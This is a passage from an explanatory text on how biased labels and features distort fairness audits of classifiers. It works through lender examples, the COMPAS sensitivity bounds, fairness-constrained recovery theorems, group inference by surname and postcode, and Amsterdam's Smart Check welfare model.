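| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 56% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when judged by true outcomes, but appears to violate the last two when judged by the files. It also seems to favour group 2, the group whose records are inaccurate, because it approves more of that group's apparent defaulters.

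The recorded true positive rate is correct because the 350 recorded repayers are a random sample of the 500 real ones. The 650 recorded defaulters are a mixture of 500 real defaulters, of whom the classifier approves 20%, and 150 repayers, of whom it approves 80%. If ρ is the share of recorded negatives who are really positive, then

recorded FPR = (1 − ρ) × true FPR + ρ × TPR

Here ρ is 150/650, or 0.23, which gives 0.34.

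### Enforcing a criterion on the same files

A lender that trusts these files might change its decisions until they satisfy equalized odds in the recorded data. It could keep group 2's decisions the same and make group 1's worse by approving a random 18% of the group 1 applicants it would have refused and refusing a random 5% of those it would have approved. Both groups would then have a recorded true positive rate of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 34%.

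In reality, the lender would now approve 34% of group 1's defaulters and 20% of group 2's. Overall, it would approve 57% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and 70% of the approved applicants in group 1 would repay, compared with 80% in group 2. Of the criteria the classifier satisfied before, only equal opportunity would still be met.

Other ways of equalizing the recorded rates have the same problem. By the formula above, the true false positive rates must still differ by ρ × (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are group 2's true rates. The difference disappears only if the classifier doesn't distinguish repayers from defaulters in group 2.

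Predictive parity is even harder to enforce. Group 2's recorded predictive value is 0.7 times the true one, so it can't exceed 70% even if every approved applicant repays. To make the recorded values equal, the lender would have to approve enough defaulters in group 1 to lower that group's predictive value to 70% or less.

A disparity can also grow while appearing to shrink, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler effect". In the experiment that shrank the outlines of women's faces, they raised the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original ones. With half the outlines altered, penalties for violating equalized odds or demographic parity left the gap measured against the original outlines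 at 5.6 to 5.8 points, no better than ordinary training.

### Which criteria survive which errors

The next table extends the lender's case to other label errors in one group. "Reliable" means the rate in the records equals the true rate. "At random" means everyone in the group with the same true outcome has the same chance of being mislabeled.

| Label error | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predictive value |
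|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives recorded as negative, at random | Reliable | Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Negatives recorded as positive, at random | Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Errors in both directions, at random | Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Errors that depend on features | Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The approval rate doesn't use outcomes, so label errors can't affect it. That doesn't make demographic parity the right goal.

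*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives a small example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong, with errors in both directions. A rule that gives both groups a true positive rate of 50% on the recorded labels has a rate of 50% in the first group and 67% in the second when measured against the correct labels. In another example from the paper, enforcing equal rates on the recorded labels cuts the correctly labelled group's true positive rate from 100% to 50%.

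Even errors that are equally common in both groups can distort a comparison. Suppose the lender recorded 30% of repaid loans in each group as unpaid, but only 30% of group 2 repaid. If the classifier's actual true positive rate is 80% and its actual false positive rate is 20% in both groups, the recorded false positive rate would be 34% in group 1 and 27% in group 2, because group 2 has fewer repayers to misrecord. Predictive parity is safer here, since both groups' predictive values shrink by the same factor.

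Errors that depend on features can make even equal opportunity look violated. Suppose the files still misrecord 150 of group 2's repayers, but the errors are concentrated at branches whose customers tend to have either high or low scores. The true positive rate is actually 80%, but the recorded rate falls to 71% if the classifier would have approved all 150, and rises to 100% if the errors include all 100 repayers it would have refused. An auditor therefore needs to know which repayers were mislabeled as well as how many.

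*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a case where base rates really change but a classifier's true and false positive rates within each group stay the same. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity can fail. If only 35% of group 2 really repaid, and the lender still approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, it would approve 41% of the group instead of 50%. If the records falsely show a fall to 35%, demographic parity holds and equalized odds appears to fail.

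### When a lender sets its thresholds on biased labels

The table shows whether an auditor can trust a measured rate. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) study what happens when a firm uses the faulty data to choose its decision rule.

In their model, each applicant has a single score, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. The firm gains u₊ from accepting a qualified applicant and loses u₋ from accepting an unqualified one. It chooses a threshold for each group to maximise its expected profit while satisfying a fairness criterion in its data. The firm therefore knows each applicant's group, unlike a blind classifier.

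In the main case, a firm's data understate the disadvantaged group's chance of being qualified by the same factor β at every score. If β is 0.7, a true chance of 80% appears as 56%. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that if the firm chooses thresholds that satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates on these data, the thresholds also satisfy that criterion on correct data. The same is generally not true of equal false positive rates. The reason is the same as in the lender's table. The people still recorded as qualified have the same distribution of scores as all qualified people in the group, but the people recorded as unqualified now include some who are qualified.

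The criteria that survive don't prevent all the harm. Under each constraint, the thresholds rise for both groups, so fewer people are accepted. With demographic parity, the firm chooses thresholds that satisfy

n₁γ₁ + n₂βγ₂ = u₋/(u₊ + u₋)

where n₁ and n₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the true chances that applicants exactly at each threshold are qualified. The right side is the chance at which accepting someone breaks even. When β falls, the left side becomes too small, and the firm has to raise both thresholds to restore the balance. The data errors concern only one group, but the constraint passes some of their cost to the other.

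Without a fairness constraint, only the disadvantaged group's threshold rises, sometimes so far that it excludes everyone in that group. Liao and Naghizadeh tested this with FICO credit scores, assuming that a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns. The lender then breaks even on a borrower with a 10/11, or 91%, chance of repaying. Once the data miss more than 9% of Black borrowers' repayments, even a borrower certain to repay has a recorded chance of repaying below 91%, so the profit-maximising lender refuses every Black applicant. All the fairness constraints they tested prevented this.

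In the same test, demographic parity and equal true positive rates continued to hold as the labels became more biased, but the gap in false positive rates rose from under 1 percentage point to about 4. Equalized odds also seemed robust on these data, but it did worse on the Adult and German Credit datasets. For those two datasets, the researchers changed training labels, trained constrained classifiers and measured the gaps on unaltered test data. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to each gap as the bias increased, so a slope near zero means the criterion was robust.

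| Labels changed | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high-earning women marked as low earners | −0.007 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Adult: low-earning men marked as high earners | 0.001 | 0.544 | 0.028 | 0.575 |
| German: good credit risks under 30 marked as bad | −0.015 | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| German: bad credit risks over 30 marked as good | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.166 |

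When errors favour the advantaged group, the theory predicts that demographic parity and equal false positive rates will still hold but equal true positive rates will not. Results on the Adult dataset clearly fit this prediction, but those on German Credit don't. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest two reasons. Bad risks over 30 make up only 15% of the German Credit data, so there were few labels to change, and the true positive rates started at 0.92 and 0.85, leaving little room to rise.

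These experiments treat the original data as correct, although its labels may also contain errors. The theorem also depends on β being the same at every score. If a bank misrecorded repayments mostly among low-scoring members of group 2, the recorded repayers would no longer be representative of all actual repayers, and equal opportunity could fail too.

### Thresholds set on faulty features

Liao and Naghizadeh also consider errors in the scores. If the data misstate the scores of only one group's qualified members, false positive rates remain equal, because that criterion doesn't involve qualified people. Similarly, true positive rates remain equal if only the unqualified members' scores are wrong. If the data understate the scores of everyone in the group, the classifier generally fails all the criteria, including demographic parity.

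In an experiment with synthetic credit data, the researchers lowered the estimated average score of the disadvantaged group's qualified members. Equal false positive rates still held, but demographic parity and equal true positive rates did not. When the error was small, the firm sometimes set a lower threshold for this group than it would have with correct data, so understating a group's scores doesn't always raise its threshold.

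These failures arise because the firm sets its thresholds on faulty scores and then applies them to correct ones. The college whose test gives group 2 scores that are ten points too low could equalize admission rates by requiring 70 from group 1 and 60 from group 2. If it then fixed the test but kept those thresholds, it would admit half of group 1 and three-quarters of group 2. The rates would stay equal if it kept using the faulty test.

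Fairness criteria for decisions depend only on group, decision and outcome. An error in a feature can change the decisions, but it doesn't make an audit of them wrong if the outcomes are correct and the same error continues when the classifier is in use. A label error is harder to detect because the auditor judges the decisions against the labels.

### How hidden reoffending changes the COMPAS results

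With real data, an auditor rarely knows how many labels are wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) therefore uses sensitivity analysis, calculating what an audit's results would be under different amounts of label error. The paper applies this method to COMPAS, which its developers and critics both judged by rearrests.

Their sensitivity parameter, α, is the share of a group's members who reoffended but have no recorded rearrest. It is the sum of α₁, for those with higher-risk scores, and α₀, for those with low scores. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that nobody is wrongly arrested and that the records are correct for Black defendants. For white defendants, α is then the additional reoffending that the records miss.

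Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the recorded shares of white defendants in the four cells of the confusion table. Each hidden reoffender with a higher-risk score moves from FP to TP, and each one with a low score moves from TN to FN. The true rates are therefore

true FPR = (FP − α₁)/(FP + TN − α)

true FNR = (FN + α₀)/(FN + TP + α)

true PPV = (TP + α₁)/(TP + FP)

If α is known but its division between higher-risk and low scores is not, the two extreme cases give the bounds. The false positive rate is lowest when all the hidden reoffenders have higher-risk scores and highest when they all have low scores. The same two cases bound the false negative rate and the predictive value. These bounds are sharp, meaning they can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

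An α of 0.12 would raise white defendants' base rate from the recorded 39% to 51%, the same as Black defendants' rate. About 23% of white reoffenders would then have escaped rearrest. The table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

| Who the hidden white reoffenders are | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the records are correct) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
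| All had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| A random sample of people without a rearrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| The same mix of scores as recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All had higher-risk scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| For comparison: Black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |

Equal base rates would not have made COMPAS's error rates equal. Whatever scores the undetected reoffenders had, the false positive rate would still be much lower for white defendants than for Black defendants, and white reoffenders would still be more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score.

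For most divisions of α, the disparities are larger than in the records. The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if α₁ is at most 0.3 times α₀, and the gap in false negative rates only if α₁ is at least 1.09 times α₀. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must grow. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that the false negative gap would shrink, because COMPAS would have to flag hidden reoffenders at a higher rate than rearrested ones.

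Predictive parity, the main defence of COMPAS, would often fail as well. If hidden reoffenders had the same mix of scores as recorded ones, 77% of white defendants with higher-risk scores would have reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with such scores. The score would then understate white defendants' risk relative to Black defendants'.

### How little error can change a calibration test

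Calibration compares defendants with the same score, so it depends on smaller numbers of people. The researchers first used a regression to test whether race helps predict the outcome once the score is known. COMPAS passed on the recorded data, but at an α of 0.04 it could fail under some patterns of hidden reoffending, and at an α of about 0.07 it might fail under every pattern.

A more flexible test compares the groups separately at each score. COMPAS fails this test if only 20 white reoffenders are hidden, all with a score of 8. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score can be hidden, 30 are needed, spread over scores 6, 7 and 8. These are the most damaging patterns possible, so they show how little error could reverse the result, but not how likely a reversal is.

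A tool that is miscalibrated against the records may also be calibrated for the true outcome. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and tested it on 55,031 offenders. The score overstated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But if 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) were never rearrested, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records would have introduced a bias.

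COMPAS ranks defendants about equally well in both groups when judged by rearrests, with an AUC of 0.69 in each. If α is 0.12, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Assumptions about who escapes arrest can narrow this range. For example, if every white reoffender had the same chance of escaping arrest, the recorded false negative rate would be exactly right, as the true positive rate was in the lender's case.

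Enforcing a criterion on biased records can create a disparity, as in the lender's case, but it can also reduce an existing one. The researchers compared four classifiers that each flagged about 30% of defendants, two of which they had adjusted for equal opportunity on the faulty records. For the unadjusted classifiers, no pattern of hidden white reoffending with an α of up to 0.2 could equalize the error rates. Equality was possible for the adjusted classifiers once α exceeded 0.08, and at 0.12 one of them came close to it for a particular division of the hidden reoffenders.

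### Is white reoffending really more hidden?

The COMPAS analysis examines an assumption without showing that it is true. The assumption is most plausible for drug offences, where Black users face higher odds of arrest. For violent crime, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combines police records with a survey of victims that also covers unreported crimes. About half of violent offences reach the police, and about one in five leads to an arrest. Crimes with white offenders lead to arrest somewhat more often, but after adjusting for the circumstances of the crime and for unreported offences, the differences are mostly small, with robbery the main exception.

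If reoffending by Black defendants is hidden too, each group needs its own α. The same formulas give bounds for each group, but the comparison between groups depends on two unknown values of α and on how each divides between high and low scores, so even the direction of a disparity may become uncertain.

Researchers can't get these numbers from police records. The national data used in the study of arrests for violent crimes don't identify offenders, so researchers can't follow a person from one offence to the next. Fogliato and colleagues note that most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100 and has a low probability of arrest for each. An arrest rate per crime therefore doesn't show α, the share of reoffenders who escape arrest altogether.

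### Sensitivity across many datasets

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of analysis into a general method. The user draws a causal diagram of how the data arose and sets a limit on the amount of error, and a program finds the most extreme values that a fairness metric could have. The method reproduces the COMPAS bounds, which became much tighter when the researchers assumed that errors don't depend on features. They warn that such an assumption, if unrealistic, can give a false sense of security.

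They applied the method to 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Every dataset had at least one of three problems: proxy labels, selection bias, or a policy of the institution's own that affects the outcome. About 60% had all three. An example of the third problem is a lender that charges one group higher interest and so causes some of the defaults it later records.

Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile, with criteria based on error rates in between. Different kinds of error can also add up quickly. On the Adult data, when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds could have the largest violation possible. This is again a worst case, and an auditor with good evidence about the errors could rule out many of the patterns that produce it. Without such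 evidence, an audit's result may mean very little.

### Unequal base rates that exist only in the records

The impossibility theorems apply to whichever outcomes an auditor uses. In the lender's files, the base rates are 50% and 35%, so a classifier that makes mistakes can't generally satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. The same classifier satisfies both when judged by true outcomes. The conflict comes entirely from the misrecorded loans, so a lender that treated it as unavoidable would be choosing between criteria it could satisfy together.

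Biased data can also hide a violation. In the earlier disease register example, true rates of 20% and 30% both appeared as 18%. An imperfect classifier could satisfy every criterion on the register's data, but by the theorems, it would violate at least one of them in reality.

Equal true base rates make it mathematically possible for a classifier to have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. An existing score can still be unfair, because its errors also depend on how it ranks people and where its threshold lies. Even if white and Black defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often, COMPAS would not meet both criteria.

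## What can be repaired, and on what assumptions

Enforcing a fairness criterion on faulty records can create a disparity, as it did with the lender's files, but sometimes it removes one. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier, even if many of one group's positive outcomes are missing or mislabelled. In that case, a lender that cared only about accuracy would still have a reason to enforce the criterion.

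### The recovery theorem

Suppose group 2 makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best rule, the most accurate one that the features allow. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The best rules approve the same share of each group.
- They are wrong with the same probability η, below one half, for every person in either group. Together with the first assumption, this makes the true base rates equal.
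- Only group 2's data are biased.
- The training data are unlimited.

Dropout and mislabeling corrupt group 2's data. Dropout leaves a share β₊ of the people with positive outcomes and a share β₋ of those with negative ones. The records then list a share m of the remaining positives as negative. Both happen at random among people with the same true outcome.

The training program looks for the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those with equal true positive rates in the biased data. It finds the best rule if

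(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2m)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2m)β₊] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone, and the second that it has fewer than approving everyone. The best rule needs to be compared only with these two alternatives. Blum and Stangl show that any rule satisfying the constraint can be changed, without adding recorded errors, until it only refuses too many people or only approves too many, by the same amount in both groups. Its recorded error rate is then a weighted average of the best rule's and that of refusing or approving everyone, so it can't be lower than both.

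Suppose a lender has 2,700 applicants in group 1 and 900 in group 2. Half of each group would repay. The best rule approves half of each group and is right two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds of group 2's repayers are missing from the data.

| Best rule's decision | Group 1: repaid, defaulted | Group 2, in reality: repaid, defaulted | Group 2, in the data: repaid, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900, 450 | 300, 150 | 100, 150 |
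| Refuse | 450, 900 | 150, 300 | 50, 300 |

Among the group 2 applicants whom the best rule approves, defaulters now outnumber repayers. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects every group 2 applicant, as the next table shows.

| Rule | Recorded errors, group 1 | Recorded errors, group 2 | Total | True positive rates in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 900 | 200 | 1,100 | 67% and 67% |
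| Best rule for group 1, refuse all of group 2 | 900 | 150 | 1,050 | 67% and 0% |
| Refuse everyone | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 | 0% and 0% |
| Approve everyone | 1,350 | 450 | 1,800 | 100% and 100% |

Equal opportunity excludes the second row. A lender that refuses all of group 2 must also refuse all of group 1's repayers, which adds 450 errors to avoid 50. The lender therefore chooses the best rule, which makes 300 real errors in group 2 instead of 450.

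The theorem covers very severe bias. If group 2 is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

### Why other criteria recover less often

A constraint can lead to the best rule only if that rule satisfies the constraint in the biased data. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity there, because random losses don't change its true positive rate for group 2.

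Equalized odds also works in the example, because the best rule's false positive rate is 33% in both groups. But suppose nobody is missing from the files, and they instead list half of group 2's repaid loans as defaults. The best rule's recorded false positive rate in group 2 then rises to 44%, so equalized odds excludes it.

Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data, because the best rule approves 250 of the 600 group 2 applicants who remain, or 42%, compared with 50% of group 1. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong, but mislabelling doesn't affect approval rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule, and the mislabelled version of the example meets them. The conditions also seem to allow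 recovery in some cases where people are missing and the best rule violates demographic parity in the data, but Blum and Stangl's counterexample rules out recovery in those cases.

### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of unlimited data is the easiest to test. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, added known biases to simulated data, trained classifiers under an equalized odds constraint, and measured how often they agreed with the best classifier. The model had only seven parameters. When positive cases from the minority were missing, average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than constrained training if no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases were missing. An organisation with a small dataset and mild bias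 might therefore gain nothing from the constraint.

Unequal base rates do more damage. In one simulation, the best classifier approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positive cases were missing. The constrained classifier agreed with the best one on only 42% of minority cases, less than the 50% expected from random decisions. The true base rates were close, at 56% and 50%, because the simulated outcomes were very noisy. But the best classifier's true positive rates were 86% and 60%, so it did not satisfy the constraint. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) explains that the most accurate classifier may violate a fairness constraint even on correct data. At the bank in the first example, an equal opportunity constraint would lead training away from the most accurate rule.

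The sandbox classifiers also did badly when label errors were more common in one group. This doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's main theorem, which concerns equal opportunity, because they had already shown that equalized odds can't correct label bias.

Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption that the best rule is equally likely to misjudge everyone. They let the chance of a wrong judgement vary from person to person, provided it stays below some limit under one half. The same inequalities are then sufficient, with that limit in place of η. Equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates, needs to be a separate assumption. Sharma and Deshpande infer that the best rule satisfies it if the groups have equal base rates and the rule approves equal shares of them, but Hedden's coins are a counterexample. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, and the best rule predicts heads for half the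 coins in each, yet it identifies 90% of the heads in one room and 60% in the other.

A classifier that can leave uncertain cases to a person can recover the best decisions on the remaining cases without assuming that errors are evenly spread. This still requires the best rule to satisfy equal opportunity on those remaining cases.

The remaining assumptions concern the bias itself. First, group 1's data must be a reliable guide. In the lender's example, if two-thirds of group 1's repayers were missing too, refusing everyone would produce 600 recorded errors, compared with 800 for the best rule, and the constraint would allow the lender to refuse everyone. Second, repayers must be missing from the data at random. If the 150 group 2 repayers left in the data were 50 whom the best rule approves and 100 whom it refuses, the rule's recorded true positive rate would be 33% in group 2 and 67% in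 group 1, so the constraint would exclude it.

Even if the best rule satisfies the constraint, another rule may have fewer recorded errors. Suppose group 1 had only 180 members. Refusing everyone would then produce 240 recorded errors, compared with 260 for the best rule, so constrained training would refuse both groups. Ordinary training would still have served group 1. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) shows that such harm can occur more widely, and derives the conditions under which a constraint leads to the best classifier.

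Their simplest result concerns a constraint that both groups have the same error rate. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the constraint makes both 18%. The constraint then increases total errors if the majority makes up more than 60% of the people on whom the classifier will be used, and reduces them if it makes up less. A developer therefore needs to know the makeup of that population as well as the makeup of the training data.

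### The repair needs group membership

Institutions built blind classifiers out of concern that decisions might depend on group membership. Yet comparing true positive rates during training requires data on each person's group. Blum and Stangl also allow a different rule for each group, so the classifier must either receive group membership or infer it from other features. If one rule were best for both groups, the lender could learn it from group 1's accurate data.

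A lender could use group membership to train a classifier but leave it out of the classifier's inputs. The lender would then recover a different rule for each of two groups only if it could tell from the features which rule to apply to each applicant. Removing group information from the features would prevent this repair, and in some places the law may forbid giving groups different thresholds.

### What other repairs need to know

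| Repair | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How common missing or mislabelled cases are, by group and outcome | Errors that cancel out in the totals |
| Relabelling | Which individual records are wrong | People missing from the data |
| Several measures of one construct | Measures whose errors are unrelated | A bias shared by all the measures |
| Rechecking a sample | A reliable way to establish true outcomes | People missing from the data |
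| Trial decisions | Someone willing to bear the cost of wrong decisions | Errors in how outcomes are recorded |

Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. In the example with missing repayers, a third of group 2's repayers remain, so each should count three times. The 100 repayers whom the best rule approves then count as 300, against 150 defaulters, so ordinary training approves that part of group 2 again. Blum and Stangl calculate the weight by comparing group 2's recorded base rate with group 1's, which is justified only if the groups' true rates are equal (the "we're all equal" assumption).

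Two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a quarter of each group has a positive outcome, and the features predict it perfectly. Group 2 has 1,200 people, of whom 300 are positive. The records list half of these as negative, and two-thirds of the 900 true negatives are missing from the data. The data contain 150 labelled positives among 600 people, which is still a quarter, so the weights don't change. But half of the people the classifier should approve are labelled negative. With slightly more mislabelling, ordinary training would refuse all of group 2. Equal opportunity could still recover the best rule if group 1 were large enough.

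Correcting a rate is easier than relabelling individuals. A lender that knows its files miss 30% of repayments in group 2 can divide the recorded repayment rate of 42% by 0.7 to get the true rate of 60%. It still doesn't know which recorded defaulters repaid. If it wrongly assumed a miss rate of 20%, it would calculate a repayment rate of 52.5%.

Rechecking a random sample can supply the missing figure, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In the earlier audit example, the files listed 650 members of group 2 as defaulters. Suppose the lender investigated 100 of them and found that 23 had repaid. The share of all 650 who had repaid could plausibly be between 15% and 31%. If the errors were random, the classifier's true false positive rate in group 2 would be between about 13% and 26%. The rate in group 1 is 20%, so the lender still wouldn't know which group's defaulters it approved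 more often.

When no single measure of a construct is reliable, several measures together can replace a recheck, but only if they don't share the same error. The work that combined costs and diagnoses into an estimate of health used this approach.

When outcomes are missing because of past refusals, an institution can collect some of them by making some decisions at random. A bank could lend to randomly chosen applicants with short credit histories. If 20% of such applicants would repay, the bank would need about 60 loans to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 48 of those loans would default. Testing randomly chosen hospital patients is much less risky. A court that released defendants at random would learn about those it usually detains, but it would still observe arrests rather than offences.

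### Auditing without recorded groups

Many organisations can't compare groups because they have never recorded people's group membership. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) describes several ways to get this information, including asking people directly, linking records to another dataset and inferring membership. Each has risks. Inference can misrepresent people's identities, and a new list of sensitive characteristics can be misused. An auditor can also compare areas with different racial compositions without assigning a race to anyone, but the result describes areas rather than racial groups.

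Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method in the United States, estimates the probability that someone belongs to a racial group from their surname and address. It starts with how common each group is among people with that surname, then adjusts for how likely members of each group are to live in that area. An auditor can use the resulting probability, such as 80%, in different ways.

In the town with two postcodes and two groups of equal size, an auditor who estimates group membership from postcode alone can see only the last column of approval rates.

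| Postcode | Group 1's share | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| South | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |

The bank approves 68% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, a true gap of 26 percentage points. One estimate counts every northerner as 80% group 1 and 20% group 2, and every southerner the other way round. This gives approval rates of 61.6% and 48.4%, a gap of only 13 points, because each average includes members of the other group. Another estimate regresses approval on the probability of belonging to group 1. The approval rate rises by 22 points as that probability rises from 20% to 80%, which implies a gap of 37 points between 0% and 100%.

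Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, calculate the exact error of each estimate. Let d be the decision, A be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, and b the estimated probability that A is 1. With enough data,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(d, A | b)] / Var(A)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(d, b | A)] / Var(b)

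The first covariance is positive here because the bank favours group 1 within each postcode. The second is positive because the bank favours northerners within each group. The formulas give 26 − 13 = 13 and 26 + 11 = 37, so the truth lies between the two estimates. The same is true when both covariances are negative. If their signs differ, the estimates are both too high or both too low, so they don't bound the truth. If the bank decided only by postcode, the first covariance would be zero and the weighted estimate would be exact.

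To check the signs, an auditor needs to know the group of at least some people. Elzayn and colleagues give the example of the US tax agency, which doesn't record race, but researchers studying its audits matched some taxpayers to voter registrations that did. Meta has surveyed users about their race for its work on disparities in advertising. On voting data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

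The same approach can limit disparities during training through a fairness constraint, even when most people's group is unknown. But the group probabilities must be accurate for the people under study. For equal opportunity, these are people with positive outcomes, who may differ from other residents of the same area. The bounds also account only for uncertainty about group membership, so if the outcomes are mislabelled, the true gap in equal opportunity may lie outside them.

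### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several repairs on Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Investigators could request bank statements or visit applicants' homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and published details of the model. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

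Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of recorded addresses. It didn't use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations and had both problems described earlier, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate and the label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

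The city wanted each group to have the same false positive share (the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group) rather than the same false positive rate. The table gives results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who didn't need investigation | 26% | 44% |
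| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged | 40% | 33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the reverse. The figures imply recorded base rates of 47% and 60%, so if the labels were right, part of the conflict between the criteria was unavoidable. If caseworkers had labelled non-Dutch applicants too harshly, part of the conflict came from errors in the labels.

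Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. This kind of sample recheck suits the city's chosen measure, which needs outcomes only for flagged people, but it can't show how many problems the model missed. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

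The city then reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the nationality was non-Western, and did the reverse for other cases. This brought the groups' recorded base rates closer together but didn't identify which labels were wrong. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same false positive share. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the city hadn't included in its bias analysis.

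Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, presented Smart Check as more effective than staff and as treating almost all the sensitive groups examined more equally than staff did.

The 2023 live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and didn't confirm either claim. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

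Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible given how common positive labels were in the training data. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance could also have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 13% of the men, a difference of 22% or more between the sexes would arise about one time in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

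Investigating a random sample of applications, whatever their scores, would have given the city better evidence about base rates and missed cases. It would also have put more people who had done nothing wrong through an intrusive process. The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, although it had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals and had not corrected it.
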